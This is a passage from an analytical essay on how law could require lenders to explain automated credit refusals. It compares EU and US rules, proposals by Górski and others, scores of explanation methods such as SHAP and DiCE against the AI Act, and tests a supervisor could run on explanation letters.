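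The person affected by a decision may still not know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing summaries of how the model works and, where possible, case workers who know the model and earlier disputes. They admit that this makes counterfactuals much more burdensome to provide than their supporters hoped.

### Reasons instead of mechanisms

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that technical explanations show how a system reached a conclusion, when the law should be concerned with what justifies it. This distinction comes from the philosophy of science. A judge doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain, but she has to give reasons for her decision, and she can't simply say that an expert told her the answer. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give reasons for its decision, not just cite the score.

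On this view, a lender should state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and give an argument that leads from them to the decision. Górski also cites official guidelines under which the company should say which kinds of data it used, why they are relevant and how it used them. Our lender might write that it considers missed payments in the past year because customers who missed one defaulted twice as often as others. The applicant could answer that she missed hers because of an illness that is now over.

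The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment offers some support, since people who saw the exact rule were worse at noticing that it ignored important facts. But Górski goes too far in saying that numerical weights are useless to consumers. Our applicant can use them to check whether she would have got the loan if her debt had been recorded correctly.

Justifications can also mislead. Górski himself points out that the reasons a judge gives can differ from what influenced the decision, and he describes justification as persuasive. He suggests that language models might help to write justifications for lenders, but a persuasive letter with no reliable connection to the scoring model would be worse than a dull list of points. The lender would therefore have to justify the rule it actually applied.

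### What the lender would hand over

| Proposal | What the applicant gets | How she could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and colleagues | Her recorded data, a few test inputs, the extent of disagreement among comparable models, and a chance to submit new evidence | Show that a debt of 5 gives 40 points, or argue from her savings |
| Huang and Grote | A limited number of queries, a summary of the model and, if possible, a case worker | Test her own suspicions |
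| Górski | The facts, the rules and the reasons that connect them to the refusal | Dispute whether the reasons apply to her |

Only the first two would let her test the model, and only Górski's would make the lender defend its rule.

### Whether the law already provides this

The law can at most require that people get enough information to discover grounds for reversing a decision, if such grounds exist. It can't require every explanation to supply them, because an accurate explanation of a correct refusal should leave the applicant with nothing to contest. The Court of Justice of the European Union comes close to this when it says that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. A standard explanation such as a counterfactual doesn't provide enough information by itself, as Freiesleben and colleagues conclude.

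They argue, cautiously, that the GDPR already entitles people to all of their evidence. Their argument is strongest for false data, because people can get a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected, even if a human made the decision. Correcting the file doesn't automatically make the lender reconsider a refusal, but under the Consumer Credit Directive the applicant can ask for a review if the assessment was automated. In the United States she can dispute errors in her credit report, but federal law gives her no general right to make the lender reconsider.

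The GDPR and the directive also give her a right to express her point of view about an automated decision, so she can put forward evidence the model did not use. Neither specifies how much weight the lender must give to what she says.

The right to query a model is less certain. The Court of Justice's suggestion about changes in a person's data might cover a few tests, but the court didn't say that the applicant may choose them. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court held in 2023 that a company only has to disclose the general weights of its factors, and courts have generally refused to let people recalculate their own scores. The Amsterdam ruling came before the Court of Justice's judgment on explanations, so its authority is now doubtful.

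The claim to information about other models is the weakest. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a recital that companies should minimise errors, and recitals create no rights. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure the company applied, and the lender didn't apply the models it rejected and may never have trained any. Germany's new scoring law could help a little, because companies there must say how informative a particular score is. Our applicant might then learn how uncertain the lender's estimate was, but not whether another model would have approved her.

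## Ways to write the rule and check that it is met

Once lawmakers know what information an applicant needs, they have to write a duty that lenders can follow and supervisors can enforce. They could state only the result an explanation must achieve, approve particular methods, or set tests that every explanation must pass. They could also favour readable models, or require lenders to show more to a supervisor or court than to the applicant. A law can combine several of these options.

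| Design | What our applicant would receive | What a supervisor could check | Who bears the cost | How a lender could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required result | Whatever the lender thinks will let her understand and challenge the refusal | Whether readers can do so | Lenders, who must guess what is enough, and applicants who have to sue over bad letters | Use safe, standard wording |
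| Approved methods | The output of an approved tool, such as factors ranked by SHAP | Whether the lender used the tool | Standards bodies, and applicants whose cases the tool explains badly | Choose a convenient baseline |
| Required properties, with tests | Statements that pass the tests, such as "a debt of 5 would have been enough" | Whether they pass again when the supervisor repeats the tests | Lenders, who must keep records, and supervisors, who need technical staff | Make true but useless statements, such as "an income of 400 would have been enough" |
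| Preference for readable models | Her figures, the points and the pass mark | The whole rule | Lenders, and applicants too if the rule predicts less well | Apply a simple formula to features that nobody can read |
| Deeper disclosure to a supervisor or court | A short letter | The model, the records and the lender's own tests | Lenders, and the public that pays for supervision | Hand over files that nobody examines |

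### Leaving the method to the lender

Most existing law states the result an explanation must achieve. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires explanations that enable people to challenge decisions, and US law requires specific and accurate reasons. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, and a lender can fit the explanation to its model.

A lender can't be sure what will satisfy a court, so it has a reason to copy wording that has never caused trouble. Blattner and colleagues report that US lenders can use the regulator's sample reasons, or similarly broad ones, to reduce legal uncertainty and to avoid revealing how they assess people. They ask how much information is lost when a lender compresses 100 or even 10,000 features into four such phrases. They didn't measure this loss, because their experiments tested only how well tools find the features behind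 a refusal, not how lenders then describe those features. A supervisor would have to check both steps to detect what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without any real effect.

A supervisor can test for the required result directly. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, researchers planted errors in invented cases and counted how many people challenged them. A supervisor could do the same with a lender's standard letter. It would show volunteers a record of a payment missed sixteen months ago and a letter based on a figure of six months, then count how many noticed the error. This test needs no access to the model. Testing every decision would be expensive, but lenders presumably write most letters from a few templates.

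### Approving particular methods

A list of accepted methods gives lenders more certainty and especially helps small ones that can't afford to develop their own. The two comparison groups in the official interpretation of Regulation B already work a little like such a list. In the European Union, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the AI Act. Günther and colleagues explain that suppliers that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has published the standards' references in its Official Journal. They suggest that suppliers could prepare explanation cards under Article 13 for lenders to use when writing to applicants. This would move some of the cost from the lender to the supplier.

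A list has to be very detailed to achieve much. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that a US notice should compare the applicant with people close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused her rather than approved her, and it should show her where she fell short. The Shapley method with a 75th-percentile baseline, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, allows this comparison but doesn't require it.

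Even "close to the approval line" may be too vague a description of the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payment contributed most to her lower score. When she was compared with people who had passed with payment histories more like hers, revolving credit contributed most, because they used only 27 percent of theirs on average. With the same applicant and model, a lender could therefore choose which reason to put first by choosing the comparison group, and still truthfully say that it had followed the rule.

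### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Somebody also has to decide which methods belong on the list. Sovrano and colleagues tried to do this for the AI Act. They selected ten methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys discussed, and scored each method on each of the Act's explanation duties.

A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each duty requires. For Article 86, they decided that an explanation must name every feature that matters and no others, stay stable and be brief. They counted resistance to manipulation as partly required and gave it half the weight. They didn't count completeness or level of detail.

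On the technical side, they marked each method from 1 to 5 on every property, based on published research. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the authors changed every one of them. The score for Article 86 is then

score = (faithfulness + stability and resistance + brevity) / 3

where each part is a weighted average of marks, divided by 5. For SHAP this gives (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80.

| Method | Names only features that matter | Leaves none out | Stable | Resists manipulation (half weight) | Brief | Score |
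|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules guided by SHAP) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the duties that suppliers owe to deployers and for technical documentation. Sovrano and colleagues checked the rankings by raising and lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order didn't change. But they didn't vary the marks, which matter more. DiCE got the lowest mark for stability because its answers differ from run to run. A lender could largely prevent this by fixing the random starting point of the search. DiCE would tie with SHAP at 0.80 if its stability mark were 4 instead of 1.

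The ranking also depends on legal choices. Anchors comes second only because brevity makes up a third of the score, and without brevity it would fall to seventh of the nine methods eligible under Article 86. The article requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, and a lawyer could reasonably doubt that this standard justifies giving brevity so much weight.

Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores don't prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing methods. Günther and colleagues doubt that any feature attribution could satisfy Article 86 in its current form, and a score of 0.80 doesn't contradict them, because the best method on a list may still not be good enough. The Sovrano study can show developers which properties to consider, but it would be a weak basis for a legal list of approved tools.

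### Four tests of an explanation

Instead of approving a tool, lawmakers could require certain properties and let the supervisor test for them.

| Test | What it can reveal | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the stated change | Advice that would not have worked | Permission to run the model |
| Vary the baseline | Reasons that depend on the comparison group | Permission to run the model, and other applicants' data |
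| Repeat on similar applicants | Reasons that don't separate refusals from approvals, or that change erratically | Past decisions for real applicants, or the model for invented ones |
| Compare the notice with the log | Wrong figures, or an explanation of the wrong model | The log, and the stored model to repeat the calculation |

All of these tests can be done without looking inside the model. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that a tester can find out whether a factor affected a decision by changing the inputs, so the company doesn't have to reveal how its system works.

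**The supervisor can apply the change stated in the letter.** If the letter says that a debt of 5 would have been enough, the supervisor enters 5, gets 40 points and confirms the claim. A lender could still pass this check by naming a far higher income than needed, such as 400. The supervisor can catch this by checking whether half the change would also have worked. It would for an income of 400 but not for an income of 40, since 35 gives only 30 points.

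This test is too strict for the principal reasons in a US notice, because a lender who gives them isn't promising that a change would reverse the decision. Blattner and colleagues found that changing a few features rarely overturned a refusal by a complex model, because such models give each feature little weight. It would be fairer to require that changing the named features reduce the predicted risk more than changing randomly chosen ones does.

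Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe a more general version. The tester treats the explanation as a small model of its own and checks it on slightly altered applications:

agreement = altered applications where explanation and model give the same decision / all altered applications tried

Predictions based on a letter with our lender's full points would match the formula every time. In the earlier example, LIME's slope of 1.25 points a month would predict 27.5 points and a refusal if the applicant waited six months, but the formula gives 40 points and an approval. Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggest that a law could require explanations in only a certain proportion of cases, so that a system could use more complicated logic for the few that need it. But the people in those few cases may be the unusual applicants whom a model is most likely to misjudge.

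**Varying the baseline.** Only income is among our applicant's top two reasons under both official comparison groups. The supervisor could require the lender to name every factor that ranks in the top two under either comparison. Here the lender would name three factors, which is within the CFPB's recommended maximum of four.

**Comparing similar applicants.** Suppose the lender's explanation names only debt and payment record. The supervisor searches past decisions for people with a debt of 10 and a missed payment six months ago, and finds a man with an income of 40 whom the lender approved with 80 − 40 = 40 points. Income must also have mattered. The supervisor can do this from the records alone. With access to the model, it can also invent applicants who differ slightly from her and see whether their explanations change abruptly. An abrupt change can be correct. For example, people who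 missed a payment 11 months ago and people who missed one 12 months ago should get different letters, because the formula itself jumps there.

**The supervisor compares the notice with the log.** It checks that the figures in the letter match those the model received, then repeats the calculation. It must use the version of the model that made the decision. If the lender has since changed the model to subtract 4.2 points per thousand euros of debt, the same application now scores 60 − 42 = 18, and a correct score of 20 in the letter would look wrong.

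Lenders therefore have to plan for this test. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that AI systems don't automatically store information about their decisions, and recommend designing them to keep enough to reconstruct each one. When a party to a lawsuit can't produce records it should have kept, courts can sometimes draw conclusions against it, and the same rule would be appropriate for lenders. The log also makes it harder to cheat on the other tests. A lender might give the supervisor a tidier model than the one it uses on applicants. If the model supplied reproduces thousands of logged decisions, it is probably the one the lender uses.

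*Pramana* (2026) proposes that each stated reason come with a link to its source data and a check that both the applicant and a CFPB examiner could rerun. This could prove that the six-month figure came from the lender's data, but not that the credit agency had the right date or that the payment record mattered more than debt. The paper relies on the CFPB's withdrawn 2023 circular, but the underlying duty remains.

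### Preferring readable models

Most of this testing is easy if the model is readable, because the supervisor can read its rule. The supervisor would still need the log to confirm that the lender applied it.

The main evidence against making lenders use simple, transparent models comes from *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), which considers a regulator that can take in only a limited amount of information about a lender's model. The regulator can either require a simple, transparent model or allow a complex one if a simple explanation of the model indicates that it meets the regulator's aims. The paper compares these policies for two kinds of regulator, one of which wants credit scores that still work well in a bad economy. In both cases, well-regulated complex models did better than fully transparent ones.

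This is a serious argument against banning complex models, but it has limits. The simple model in the first comparison was a linear regression with a few key variables, and other readable models often predict better. The paper also measures how well each policy serves the regulator, but doesn't measure whether a refused applicant can find a wrong date.

A preference like Rudin's would be milder than a complete ban, because a lender could still use an opaque model where no readable one performed as well. But a lender that wants to keep its opaque model has little reason to build a good readable one for comparison. The supervisor could let outside researchers try to build one, as FICO did with its competition, though the lender would have to share anonymised data.

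### Showing the supervisor more than the applicant

Górski notes that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see a system's source code, and argues that the code wouldn't help consumers even if they got it. The procedure for trade secrets also lets a court see material that the applicant can't. European law therefore already gives some parties more access than others, and lawmakers could extend this approach to test results, logs and past versions of the model.

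Supervisors can use this material to look for discrimination, which individual letters don't reveal. To detect a proxy for age or sex, somebody has to record people's age and sex. Doshi-Velez and Kortz argue that the law must allow companies to collect such data, but only for checking the system. *Unpacking the Black Box* finds that the design of the explanation matters, so a regulator worried about discrimination should ask for an explanation that targets discrimination rather than a general summary of the model.

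This design depends on a supervisor that is willing to investigate. The CFPB has stopped checking for unequal effects, so disclosing more to it would currently do little for the people those effects harm. A supervisor also can't replace the applicant in catching errors in her record. It could study the model for months without learning that she last missed a payment sixteen months ago, not six.

### The case for demanding less

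The double-standard objection is that people rarely have to explain decisions as thoroughly as critics want machines to. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give examples from US law. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, and a judge can grant a hearing with little or no explanation. Once a public agency has adopted a policy, a court usually assumes the agency's individual decisions are correct unless there is evidence against them. The reasons people do give are often inaccurate.

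The objection has some force in Europe. If a loan officer refuses our applicant because he dislikes her manner, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives her no right to an explanation. The objection is much weaker in the United States, where the duty to give reasons covers human decisions too.

The law also has particular reasons for not requiring juries to explain their verdicts. Jurors who had to do so might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones, and constant challenges could overwhelm the courts. Doshi-Velez and Kortz reply that AI systems feel no social pressure, so they don't need this protection.

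If Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right that giving reasons mainly restrains human judgement, treating human and AI decisions equally would be a mistake even if it were easy. But a refused applicant needs to check her data regardless of whether a person or a program used it.

Explanations also cost money and may displace other safeguards. A supervisor with a small staff could spend all its time on explanation letters and never check whether the model predicts well or treats groups equally. Doshi-Velez and Kortz accept that if a system makes fewer errors without explanations, it may sometimes be better just to monitor the system and make sure its errors don't fall on protected groups. But statistics can't establish whether a particular decision was wrong, so a low error rate doesn't help someone whose file contains a mistake. The two kinds of check also use many of the same records, so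 a lender that logs its inputs, decisions and model versions for one already has most of what it needs for the other.

Disclosure may also lead applicants to game the system. If our applicant knows that a debt of 5 is enough, she could borrow 5,000 euros from her brother, pay the bank and reapply. Her file would show a debt of 5 and she would score 40, although she would owe as much as before. A lender can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by asking about private loans. Revealing rules and pass marks can help people game the system, whereas showing an applicant the lender's record of her last missed payment mostly helps her correct any errors in it. Disclosure to a supervisor doesn't help applicants do this.

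### Holding machines to the human standard

Doshi-Velez and Kortz proposed in 2017 that, for the time being, an AI system should have to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a person. Companies then couldn't avoid a duty to explain by handing decisions to a machine, and they wouldn't have to build explanations that nobody needs (their example is a toaster explaining why the bread is ready). They thought society might accept a slightly less accurate system for loans if that made it possible to verify that the system doesn't discriminate.

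They also identify three conditions under which society usually expects a person to explain a decision: it affects somebody else, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is some reason to suspect an error. A refused loan clearly meets the first two. The third is a problem for our applicant, because she may need to see the lender's data before she has any reason to suspect an error. US credit law avoids this problem by entitling refused applicants to reasons even if they haven't alleged a mistake.

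The proposal is a sensible minimum, but it deals more with when a lender must explain a decision than with what the explanation must contain. It was also meant to be temporary. Doshi-Velez and Kortz expected the right standard for machines to differ from the human one in some ways, since a machine's explanations have to be planned in advance but its decisions can be reproduced. Reproducibility is a good reason to require more explanation for a scoring model's decisions than for a loan officer's. The officer can only guess what he would have decided if our applicant had owed 5,000 euros, while the lender can rerun its model with that figure and find out.
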